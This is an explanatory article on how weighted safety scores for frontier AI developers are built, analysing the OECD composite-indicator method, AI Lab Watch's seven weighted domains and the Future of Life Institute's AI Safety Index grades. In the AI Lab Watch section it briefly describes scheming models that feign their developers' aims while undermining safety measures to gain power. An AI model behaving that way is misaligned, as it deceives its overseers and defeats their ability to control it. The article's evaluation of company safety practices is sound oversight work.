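# Weighted scores for the safety practices of frontier AI developers: choosing domains and weights

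## What a weighted safety score is and how it is calculated

A weighted safety score is a single number or grade for how carefully a company manages the risks of the AI it builds. An evaluator scores the company in each of several broad areas, or domains, such as governance and transparency, then combines the results into a composite score. Each domain has a weight, which is its share of the total. Most of these scores concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

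Statisticians call a weighted score of this kind a composite indicator, and international bodies have long used such indicators to compare countries on competitiveness, innovation or technology. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which Nardo, Saisana and colleagues wrote for the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Nearly all of its advice also applies to companies.

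### Who makes the scores, and for whom

Non-profits, university groups and single researchers make these scores. AI Lab Watch is one person's project, and Stein-Perlman announced a rebuilt version of it in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out the ratings of SaferAI, another non-profit, which scores only safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies state how they identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks. Universities have produced scores on related subjects. For example, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers what companies disclose, and the AI Pluralism Index, from Mushkani's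 *Measuring What Matters*, covers how far the people whom AI affects can shape it.

The Future of Life Institute writes for policymakers and the public, and hopes that visible grades will put reputational pressure on companies in a market that rewards speed. Stelling and colleagues list more kinds of reader. Regulators can check a developer's framework against laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Investors can judge their exposure, and firms that build products on someone else's model can see what liabilities they might inherit. eWeek, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, judged the institute's grades more useful to buyers of AI systems for comparing vendors' governance than for ranking products, since the grades do not certify how safely any one model performs.

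The companies being graded also read these scores. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) argues that grading can expose weaknesses in a company's framework and give the company a reason to fix them, perhaps even starting a race to the top. There is little evidence so far that this happens. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that its survey of companies was already affecting their internal discussions (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Tegmark has a stake in the survey, though five of the nine companies did complete it. By contrast, Stanford CRFM found that companies engaged less with its index in 2025 than the year before.

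The OECD handbook describes a long dispute over whether to publish a total score at all. "Aggregators" think a total captures something real and attracts the attention of the press and policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would publish only the separate indicators, because they consider any set of weights arbitrary. The same dispute arose in the comments on Stein-Perlman's announcement, where one reader liked the breakdown by company but wanted the percentages removed, and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. The handbook does not take a side, but treats a composite score as a way to start a discussion, justified by how well it serves its stated purpose.

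### From a definition to comparable scores

The OECD sets out ten steps for building a composite score. Some of them, such as the statistical search for clusters of indicators, need far more cases than indicators. Safety scores have more indicators than companies; SaferAI, for example, applies 65 indicators to 12 companies. Every builder of a safety score goes through the remaining steps in sequence: define what the score measures, choose domains, choose indicators, collect evidence, put the results on a common scale, assign weights, combine the results, and test the score.

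The OECD warns in its handbook that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured." A definition of AI safety has to separate what a company does from how its models behave, because a company with careful procedures can still release a model that misbehaves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a tracker of model behaviour that found large differences between leading models acting as autonomous agents. The OECD advises against mixing the two kinds of measure. For example, an index of innovation performance should count new products but not research spending. The Future of Life Institute does mix them, since five of its domains mainly concern practices and plans, while the sixth, on current harms, includes models' results on safety benchmarks. There are reasons to combine them, but readers cannot tell from the overall grade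 whether a company's practices or its models' behaviour raised or lowered it.

Domains may overlap if the builder describes how, but overlap risks double counting. If two domains both reward a company for publishing its whistleblowing policy, the policy's true weight is the sum of its weights in the two domains. A high correlation between two indicators does not prove double counting. In a European index of readiness for online business, the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website correlated at 0.88, but the OECD left open whether they measured the same thing.

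Within each domain, the evaluator chooses indicators, the individual items that receive a score. Ideally the choice depends on what is worth knowing, but in practice it also depends on what outsiders can see. For example, the Future of Life Institute cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their systems. This is a loose proxy, since a company could study those risks thoroughly and still guard its own servers badly.

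Evidence comes from company documents, research papers, news reports and surveys, up to a fixed date (June 3, 2026, for the institute's latest edition). It always has gaps, so the evaluator needs a rule for handling them. Suppose a domain has four indicators, each scored from 0 to 1, and a company earns 1 and 0.5 on two of them but has published nothing on the others. Mushkani would report three figures: 0.375 if the missing indicators count as 0, 0.75 if they are left out, and 0.875 if they count as 1. Most of that range comes from the rule for missing evidence rather than the company's conduct.

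The results then have to go on one scale, because a letter grade can't be added to a count of external tests. One way is to fix the scale in advance, as Stelling and colleagues do when they score every indicator from 0%, for no mention at all, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. Another is what the OECD calls min-max, which stretches each set of scores so that the worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 100. Every score then depends on who else is in the sample. If three companies score 40, 45 and 50, min-max turns the ten-point gap between first and last into 100 points. If a fourth company that scores 0 is added, the same gap becomes 20 points.

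### Weights as exchange rates

The commonest way to combine domain scores is the weighted average:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here S is the composite score, x₁ to xₙ are a company's scores in the n domains, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The OECD points out that the weights in this formula set the rate at which points in one domain can be exchanged for points in another, although people usually read them as measures of importance. If one domain has a weight of 50% and another 25%, a company that loses one point in the first can restore its total by gaining two in the second. In general, one point in domain i is worth wᵢ/wⱼ points in domain j. A high score in one domain can therefore make up for a low score in another, which is known as offsetting.

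The choice of weights can change which company scores higher. In an invented example, Company A scores 20 on existential risk mitigation (its preparation for preventing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control), 90 on transparency and 70 on governance. Company B scores 50 on each. Under equal weights, A leads by 60 to 50. If existential risk mitigation has a weight of 60% and the other two domains have 20% each, B leads by 50 to 44.

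The ranking reverses because the exchange rate between domains changes. A trails B by 30 points on existential risk mitigation and leads by 60 points on the other two domains combined. Under equal weights, a point counts the same in every domain, so A leads overall. At 60/20/20, a point on existential risk mitigation counts as much as three points elsewhere, so A would need a 90-point lead on the other two domains to make up its deficit. A and B tie at 50/25/25, where the exchange rate is two. If the other two domains always share the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever existential risk mitigation has less than half the total weight, and B leads above that.

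Equal weights also express a value judgement, that a point is worth the same in every domain. The OECD calls all weights "essentially value judgements", whatever statistical method produced them. Equal weights for indicators can also hide unequal weights for domains. If an index has ten indicators on transparency and four on existential risk mitigation, weighting every indicator equally gives transparency 71% of the total weight.

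A weighted average also assumes that each domain contributes to safety independently of the others. The handbook's counterexample is acid pollution, where several substances together harm plants more than the sum of their separate effects. Safety practices interact as well. A test for dangerous capabilities is worth much less if its result cannot stop a release. The Future of Life Institute found, for example, that xAI had no procedure linking a breached risk threshold to the decision to deploy. A weighted average gives testing the same credit whether or not such a procedure exists.

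### Rules that limit offsetting

The formula that combines domain scores is called the aggregation rule, and a builder who wants to limit offsetting can choose a different one. The geometric mean multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. With unequal weights, it instead raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. It still allows offsetting, but the lower a weak score is, the more another score must rise to make up for a further drop. The lowest-score rule allows no offsetting because the composite score is the company's lowest domain score.

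The OECD compares two imaginary countries on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The choice of mean also affects the incentive to improve low scores. If the uneven country raises one of its low scores by a point, its geometric mean grows by 19%, compared with 4% when the even country raises one of its scores by a point.

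Applied to the two invented companies, the rules give these results:

| Rule and weights (existential risk mitigation / transparency / governance) | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, equal weights | 60 | 50 |
| Weighted average, 50/25/25 | 50 | 50 |
| Weighted average, 60/20/20 | 44 | 50 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 50.1 | 50 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 50 |

Under the geometric mean, A's ten-point lead nearly disappears, and B overtakes A once existential risk mitigation has more than about 33.5% of the weight, compared with 50% under the weighted average. The lowest-score rule puts B far ahead but ignores everything a company does outside its worst domain. For procurement and safety-critical uses, Mushkani recommends a middle course, which keeps the average but also requires a minimum score in every domain.

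The choice of weights does not always affect which of two companies ranks higher. Suppose a company C scores 60, 95 and 75. It beats both A and B in every domain, so its weighted average is higher than theirs whatever the weights. One company dominates another when it scores at least as well in every domain. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so their order depends on the weights.

### Testing the result

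Few real cases are as clear as C's, so the builder's last step is a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the composite score under other reasonable choices to see whether the ranking holds. The OECD would vary nearly everything, including the indicators, the method for filling gaps, the scale, the weights and the aggregation rule. A simple version of the analysis leaves out one domain at a time.

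The handbook tested five weighting methods on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations score with eight indicators, using data for 23 countries. South Korea came fifth under equal weights and second when the weights came from experts who compared the indicators in pairs. Norway ranged from fifth to sixteenth. Finland came first under every method, once in a tie, even though it scored only 19 out of 100 on patents, where Japan scored 100. A leader can therefore stay first under different weights despite a low score on one indicator, but the builder of a score has to calculate the rankings under each set of weights to know whether this holds.

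### Scope, measurement and weights

The weights are only one of three possible sources of disagreement about a safety ranking, though people often blame them. The disagreement is about weights if both sides accept that company A scores 20, 90 and 70 but still rank the companies differently.

A dispute about measurement concerns the scores themselves. Perhaps A got 20 on existential risk mitigation because it publishes little, and an inspector with full access would have given it 40. At 60/20/20, A would then score 56 and lead again without any change to the weights. Such doubts are common, since the Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

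Scope is the choice of which domains and indicators an index includes. If we add a fourth domain to the example, security, where A scores 10 and B scores 60, B takes the lead by 52.5 to 47.5 under equal weights. Leaving security out had the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, but a missing row is harder to notice than a zero in a table of weights.

Differences in scope explain at least one disagreement between published indices. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch scored Meta at 5% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Meta's one-point lead means little when most scores rest on judgements in steps of 10 to 25 points, but a 15-point gap that appears in only one index needs explaining. Stelling and colleagues attribute it to having read only the companies' safety frameworks, where Meta made more explicit commitments, whereas other indices also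 credit research and model documentation. Mistral, a French developer that received an F from the Future of Life Institute, made a similar complaint about scope to Axios. It argued that the institute's approach penalises it for publishing models that anyone can download and adapt, because the businesses that use them can build in their own safety controls. If the index has no indicator for those controls, changing its weights cannot give Mistral credit for them.

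## AI Lab Watch: unequal weights chosen by one person

AI Lab Watch is the easiest published safety score to analyse, because it lists a weight for every domain and one person chose them all. Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, launched the site on April 30, 2024, with no funding or organisation behind it. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes it as a list of actions that companies could take to improve safety and an evaluation of what some of them were doing.

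AI Lab Watch was originally meant to attract attention. Weeks before the launch, Stein-Perlman concluded that it was not on course to do so, and released it largely to get feedback on whether to continue. When a reader suggested a simpler version that people could share, Stein-Perlman answered that a scorecard built for publicity would also need criteria that more people could agree on, less focus on existential risk, a credible organisation behind it, and recognised experts to do the scoring. Stein-Perlman expected someone else to produce one soon, and the Future of Life Institute's index, which a panel grades, later came close to this description.

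Stein-Perlman redid the scorecard's content from scratch in May 2025, according to AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the scorecard that September. The scores below are from July 13, 2025, and do not describe the companies' current practices.

### The seven domains and their scores

Risk assessment has the largest weight. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, experiments on how much a model helps people do harm, and preparations to check whether models will behave well when the stakes are high. Scheming risk prevention concerns models that pretend to share their developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman thinks a company that can't reliably prevent scheming should prepare to catch some scheming models and to use suspect ones safely, especially inside the company. Boosting safety research covers doing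 and publishing research on extreme risks, and helping outside researchers, such as by mentoring them and giving them deep access to models.

Misuse prevention covers safeguards against catastrophic misuse by customers who use a model through an API, an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers. Preparation for extreme security means getting ready to protect code and model parameters (also called "weights", but unrelated to the weights in a composite score) from the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Risk information sharing covers incidents, risks and capabilities, though Stein-Perlman thinks companies should keep some capabilities research private. Planning means preparing for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard.

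AI Lab Watch published these weights and scores:

| Domain | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
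| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Composite score | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Google DeepMind's 21% is a point higher than the figure that Stelling and colleagues used when they compared indices.

The next table shows how Anthropic's total is calculated as a weighted average. The last column shows the largest difference each domain can make between any two companies' totals, which is the gap between the best and worst scores in that domain multiplied by its weight.

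| Domain | Anthropic's score × weight | Points for Anthropic | Largest gap between companies, in points of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 44 × 0.27 | 11.88 | 11.88 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 3 × 0.21 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Boosting safety research | 68 × 0.14 | 9.52 | 9.52 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 × 0.12 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 3 × 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
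| Risk information sharing | 35 × 0.08 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Planning | 14 × 0.06 | 0.84 | 1.56 |
| Total | | 27.47 | |

The total of 27.47 rounds to the published 27%. The same calculation reproduces the published total for every other company except DeepSeek, which gets 1.54 rather than 1%. This difference is probably due to rounding in the table's domain scores.

More than three-quarters of Anthropic's points come from risk assessment and safety research, which together make up 41% of the weight. Lower-scoring companies often get most of their points from a single domain. Meta gets 3.92 of its 4.61 points from safety research, and xAI gets 2.24 of its 2.93 from sharing information about risks.

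Scheming risk prevention has the second-largest weight, 21%, but does little to separate the companies because they all score between 2% and 8% on it. Every company loses between 19 and 21 points there, which lowers all the totals but hardly changes the gaps between them. Planning has less than a third of that weight and separates the companies more. The effective weight of a domain, meaning how much it separates the companies, therefore depends on the spread of its scores as well as on its stated weight. The ranking mostly reflects how the companies test their models and how much safety research they publish, though a reader who sees the 21% weight could easily assume that the ranking reflects how well they prepare for scheming.

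Google DeepMind scores higher than Anthropic on scheming, security and planning. No other company beats Anthropic in any domain, so changing the weights could put only Google DeepMind ahead of Anthropic.

### Importance and signal

AI Lab Watch gives two grounds for the weights of its domains and the indicators inside them: how important each item currently is for safety, and how much an outsider can learn from it about a company's real conduct. Stein-Perlman calls the weights and many of the scores "largely judgment calls" and endorses the written assessments more than the numbers.

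These two grounds can conflict. A practice that is vital but that nobody outside the company can observe would get a high weight for importance and a low one for signal. If a builder multiplied the two, for example, a practice three times as important as another but only a third as observable would get the same weight.

Something like this may have happened with security and misuse, which are both weighted 12%. A month after the date of the table, Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, called security and the prevention of misalignment "more important and much harder than misuse prevention". (Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) The 21% weight for scheming fits that view, but the equal weights for security and misuse do not, at least if weights express only importance.

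The same article shows that security is much harder to judge from outside. OpenAI claimed to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but did not say which kinds of attacker it could keep out. xAI said its protections would stop a motivated non-state attacker, but did not justify the claim, and Stein-Perlman found it very implausible. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their safeguards against misuse, with decent evidence that these were hard to get around. Google DeepMind, however, disclosed almost nothing about its misuse safeguards, so the difference in signal is only partial. Signal is a plausible reason for the equal weights, but Stein-Perlman may just have chosen round numbers that happened to match.

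There is a good case for giving less weight to domains that nobody can measure well. If a company's security score is wrong by 30 points, its total is wrong by 3.6 points when security has a weight of 12%. With a weight of 30%, the error would be 9 points, a third of Anthropic's total score. But readers see only a single weight, so they can't tell whether 12% means "moderately important and well measured" or "vital and mostly guesswork". They also can't replace Stein-Perlman's view of importance with their own and keep the adjustment for signal. Publishing the judgements of importance and signal separately would solve this, though it would make the table slightly larger.

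Lowering a domain's weight also can't fix a score that leaves out what matters. In the discussion of the 2024 launch, a reader objected that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic because it had far more experience of protecting assets. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but found it hard to measure objectively from public information. The reader mentioned that Google used physical keys for logging in, which other companies didn't do reliably, but was unsure what a good checklist would look like. In the rebuilt version, Google DeepMind leads on security with 5% to Anthropic's 3%, a difference worth 0.24 points of the total score. That domain concerns preparation for attacks by the most capable hackers, so it still leaves out most of the everyday competence they were discussing.

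The word "currently" in the first ground also matters, because importance changes. In August 2025, after the date of the table, Google DeepMind and xAI both said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Their safeguards against misuse, which until then had largely been preparation, now had to work. A builder who weights domains by their current importance has to revisit the weights after such news, which is a lot to ask of one person working alone.

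### Objections to the 2024 version

The reader who raised Google's security was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Hendrycks posts as Dan H, and the profile links to his personal website. He also left a long list of criticisms on another forum where Stein-Perlman announced the project. Those criticisms concern the first version of the scorecard, whose domains differed from the 2025 table's and included training, deployment and internal governance.

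Hendrycks's broadest complaint was that the scoring seemed "highly fixated on rogue AIs". In risk assessment, for example, biological catastrophes appeared to get less priority than scheming models. The site's stated focus was extreme risks in general, and Hendrycks thought it should be clear up front that loss of control was treated as the main one. Even if it was the main risk, the priorities seemed wrong to Hendrycks. Hendrycks would have given half the priority to reducing risk during training, because many people who worry about rogue AI think a model could escape then.

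This dispute is partly about weights and partly about labelling, and the labelling is easier to settle. The rebuilt scorecard has a domain called scheming risk prevention with 21% printed beside it, so anyone who considers biological weapons the greater danger can see where they disagree. The rebuilt scorecard still has the same emphasis. Stein-Perlman regards misuse as a smaller problem than some others, partly because misuse would become obviously serious before it became catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering their models widely.

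The second objection was that the scorecard counted related items several times. In the training domain, a company could earn twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) as for red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). Hendrycks pointed out that outsiders can assess red teaming. He called the treatment of scalable oversight triple counting, because it was closely related to two other parts of the scorecard, on scalable alignment and on companies' alignment programmes.

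Such overlap can create a large weight that the table doesn't show. If one activity accounts for a fifth of the points in each of three domains, and each domain has a weight of 14%, the activity is worth 8.4% of the total. In the 2025 table, that would be more than the whole domain of risk information sharing. Hendrycks noted that the indicator for scalable oversight did not require a company to use the technique on the large models it released. This considerably weakens one defence a builder could offer, that the three items measure different things, such as whether a company studies a method, how good the research is, and whether the company applies it.

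The 2025 version puts safety research in one domain. The domain descriptions still overlap somewhat, since work on detecting scheming could count as safety research, as scheming risk prevention and perhaps as planning. This seems to matter little in practice. Anthropic scores 68% for safety research and 3% for scheming risk prevention, so the same work evidently does not earn much credit in both.

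Hendrycks's third objection was to the points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies commitments* makes the case for rewarding them. It argues that when a company identifies a good action, it should announce the action as well as take it, partly because the announcement makes the company more likely to follow through. Later evidence supports Hendrycks's objection. Stein-Perlman's 2025 article on safeguards quotes clauses from the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that let the companies relax their protections, or make those protections depend on what other developers do. The article predicts that the companies will probably abandon their plans for strong security.

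However, Hendrycks was not entirely consistent about promises. In the same list of criticisms, he called Microsoft's 1% for risk assessment surprising, partly because Microsoft had signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Two days after the comment on Google's security, he also complained that the scorecard gave OpenAI no credit for its "hard commitment" to devote 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Stein-Perlman replied that the promise covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, which might be quite little by 2027. A later commenter asked whether OpenAI's score for its alignment programme should drop to zero, because the superalignment team no longer existed.

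Some objections concerned weights inside a domain. Hendrycks calculated that about 20% of the points in internal governance were for not using non-disparagement agreements, which stop former employees from criticising a company, and 30% were for whistleblower policies. Companies seemed to get no points for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. Hendrycks also wanted points for how companies behave towards legislation, and mentioned SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that some companies had opposed much more strongly than others. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which gave Hendrycks an interest in the matter. Stein-Perlman offered to link to a good account of companies' lobbying, and perhaps defer to it. By July 2024 the site had a page on policy advocacy, according to the archive of Stein-Perlman's newsletter. None of the seven domains in the 2025 table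 is about lobbying.

Stein-Perlman thanked Hendrycks for the list, mentioned "some factual disagreements" without explaining them, and offered a detailed reply if other readers thought the comment showed that the project was full of mistakes. Stein-Perlman responded more fully to another reader, who pointed out that the deployment domain required specific safeguards, such as checks on customers' identity, that no company can enforce once it has published a model for anyone to download. The reader also thought those safeguards weren't worthwhile for the models of the day, which posed little risk.

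Stein-Perlman accepted the point, although it would not have changed any company's score at the time, and suggested giving credit to companies that could show they were ready to introduce a safeguard when it was needed. A commenter replied that this brought back the problem of promises, since a company might earn points just by saying it would act. For security, the commenter rejected such credit altogether and wanted companies to demonstrate real protection. The 2025 description of misuse prevention follows Stein-Perlman's suggestion and calls for companies to prepare safeguards for when their models can enable catastrophic harm.

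### Weights that readers can change

In 2024, one commenter suggested avoiding some of these arguments by letting readers change the numbers themselves. Someone who thought scalable alignment deserved more weight, or that Meta should get 0% for training, could enter that and see the new totals. The commenter said the simplest version would be a spreadsheet that people could copy, and Stein-Perlman made one straight away. Some of its totals were a point higher than the site's, probably because the site rounded down.

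Adjustable weights help show what a disagreement is about. If Hendrycks halves the weight on scheming and the ranking stays the same, the dispute over rogue AI does not affect who comes first, and the two sides can discuss the scores instead. Readers can also see how much a weight would have to change before two companies switch places. The 2025 table contains everything they need to do this without a special tool.

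Readers who change the weights of the seven domains cannot change the indicators inside them or those indicators' weights, so Hendrycks could not have added an indicator for a chief risk officer to the governance domain by adjusting its share of the total. Adjustable weights also make it easy to search for a set that puts a favourite company first. And a public ranking meant to put pressure on companies is somewhat less effective when every reader has a different one. Stein-Perlman published default weights that readers could change, which keeps most of the benefit of a shared ranking.

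### Whether to publish the numbers

Announcing the rebuilt scorecard in May 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the site as mostly a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why the site then had so many numbers, since it seemed to focus much more on the scores than on the information. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, that they conveyed "a lot of real info", and that there was no obvious way to make them less prominent without losing their value.

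A commenter called habryka, who had worked on the site's design, gave a more practical defence. Without numbers, readers would face a huge amount of prose. With the table, they can see where to look, usually where the companies' scores differ most or are unusually high or low. For example, a reader might open the row on safety research, where scores run from 0% to 68%, to find out what Anthropic publishes and xAI does not.

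This argument is convincing for the scores in the individual cells, but not for the composite score. The cells would be just as useful to readers without the bottom row and the weights. The composite score needs a separate justification, and the closest one in the exchange is Stein-Perlman's comparison with the available substitutes. That defense is reasonable for 2025, when few people had tried to score these companies, but it gets weaker as other indices appear.

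The total is also easy to misread. A reader of the 2024 version hoped that people would treat the scores as a measure of how responsible the companies were relative to one another, and warned that the top-scoring company could still cause a catastrophe. The same caution applies to the 2025 scores. Anthropic's 27% means that, in one informed person's judgement, it had done roughly a quarter of what the scorecard gives credit for, with some items counting for more than others. It doesn't estimate how likely Anthropic is to avoid a disaster.

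## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index: six equal domains graded by a panel

Unlike AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute's index uses a panel of outside experts to give the grades and weights its six domains equally, at 16.7% each. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so each expert decides how much each indicator should count.

The Future of Life Institute still presented the Summer 2026 edition as the current one on its home page in early December.

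### From evidence to grades

The institute chose nine companies, mainly those whose models ranked highly on Arena, a public leaderboard, on April 11, 2026. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it continues to invest in advanced research. Mistral is new in this edition.

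Staff then gathered public evidence on 37 indicators until June 3 and sent the companies a survey of 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. The Future of Life Institute cannot independently verify the companies' claims and must assume their official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes.

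Seven volunteer reviewers received the evidence in six grading sheets, one for each domain. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company a single letter grade in each of those domains and could add comments.

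The grades are based on fixed standards, so all nine companies could in principle earn an A. For safety frameworks, a C means a basic framework that outlines risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or governance details. An F means the company has no credible framework.

The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. These are the results:

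| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Overall score | Overall grade | Winter 2025 grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C | C |
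| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F | new |

The institute's table gives OpenAI a C overall, but the accompanying text gives it a C+. For existential safety, the highest grade in the table is D+, while the text says that no company exceeds C-.

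The index rounds scores down to letter grades. Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7), and xAI gets an F for a score just below the 0.7 of a D-, so an F can stand for anything from 0 to almost 0.7. Recalculating the index from the letters therefore gives only an approximation. Mistral's six letters average 0.12, about a third of its published score. Averaging the letters would also put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, by 0.68 to 0.57, while the published scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.01.

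### The weights that the structure hides

The six domains have equal weights but very different numbers of indicators. The next table shows the weight each indicator would have if reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally. The last column shows the total weight each domain would have if the institute gave all 37 indicators the same weight.

| Domain | Indicators | Main contents | Weight of each indicator in the total | Domain's weight if all 37 indicators count equally |
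|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws | 2.8% | 16.2% |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, incidents, military use | 1.9% | 24.3% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy, internal monitoring, safety research, support for outside researchers | 4.2% | 10.8% |
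| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, policy positions | 1.7% | 27.0% |

Weighting the indicators equally, instead of the domains, would cut existential safety from 16.7% of the score to 10.8% and raise information sharing to 27%. The equal domain weights therefore prevent the areas with the most observable facts from dominating the score. They make an indicator on existential safety count two and a half times as much as one on information sharing. This seems reasonable when the first covers whether a company has a strategy for controlling advanced AI and the second covers whether it filed a report with the G7.

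Weighting all indicators equally would not be neutral either, because someone has to decide how finely to divide each subject. The four indicators for safety frameworks are broad headings borrowed from SaferAI, which has 65 criteria. If the institute had listed all 65 as indicators and given every indicator the same weight, safety frameworks would make up 66% of the total weight.

The institute's choice of domains raises the same problem. If it merged existential safety with safety frameworks, each of the five remaining domains would count for 20%, and existential safety would make up about 10% of the total. If it split information sharing in two, existential safety would fall to 14.3%. In its account of its method, the institute says that it averages the domains but does not explain why they should count equally. The simplest defence of equal weights is that unequal ones would need an argument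 for every number, but that does not make the 16.7% for existential safety a considered estimate of its importance.

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how openly a company shares its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. Together they would make up 12.5% of the total, compared with 4.2% for the company's legal structure, which includes who controls the board. This emphasis may partly reflect the available evidence, since a non-profit, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supported the institute's research on the policies.

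The domains' effective weights also differ. Existential safety scores run only from F to D+, so the domain can separate any two companies' overall scores by at most 0.28 points, allowing for rounding. Governance scores run from F to B, and that domain separates Anthropic from the lowest-scoring company by at least 0.38 points. As with scheming in AI Lab Watch, nearly every company does badly on existential safety, so the domain lowers the totals more than it separates the companies.

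### Each reviewer's own weights

The weights inside a domain are harder to examine because they exist only in the reviewers' judgement. Suppose two reviewers agree that a company deserves an A for its benchmark results and an F for its handling of incidents. One puts 75% of the weight on benchmarks and gives a B (3.0), while the other puts 25% on them and gives a D (1.0). Readers see only the average, a C (2.0), which is also what they would see if both reviewers had weighted the two equally.

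If the reviewers agree on the score xᵢ of each indicator, the domain score is v̄₁x₁ + v̄₂x₂ + … + v̄ₙxₙ, where v̄ᵢ is the average share of the domain that they give to indicator i. That indicator's weight in the overall score is v̄ᵢ/6. In practice, reviewers also disagree about the scores, so even someone who saw all their grades could not work out the weights without asking them.

Discretion has the advantage of letting reviewers notice when one practice undermines another. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on paper, but the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. A fixed formula would have added points for the policy and subtracted points for the enforcement, whereas a reviewer can decide that the enforcement makes the policy nearly worthless. The panel's comments suggest that roughly this happened.

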